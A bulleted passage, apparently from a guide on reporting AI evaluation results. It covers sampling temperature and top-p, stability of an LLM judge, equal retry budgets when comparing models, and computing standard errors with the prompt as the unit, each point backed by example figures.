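- Temperature and top-p, for each model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 at temperature 1, which its provider requires, and used 0.7 for models without such a rule. When they switched three smaller models to temperature zero, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for another. Top-p matters because it can make a rare response impossible.
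- The judge, its version, its threshold and its error rate. When Raghavendra and colleagues had their judge grade 30 answers five times, its verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of 510 checklist items. But one failed item fails the whole answer, so the four or so unstable items could have changed the result for up to four of the 30.
- Equal attempt budgets in comparisons. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, Kimi 2.5 scored 72.7% with up to five retries and feedback after each failure, which beats Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70.2% without them. With the same help, Claude scored 77.4%.
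- Intervals that treat the prompt as the unit, when the claim extends to new prompts. For Claude Opus 5's 66.50%, the standard error across tasks is 1.91 points. Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would give 0.47 points, making the result look four times as precise as it is.
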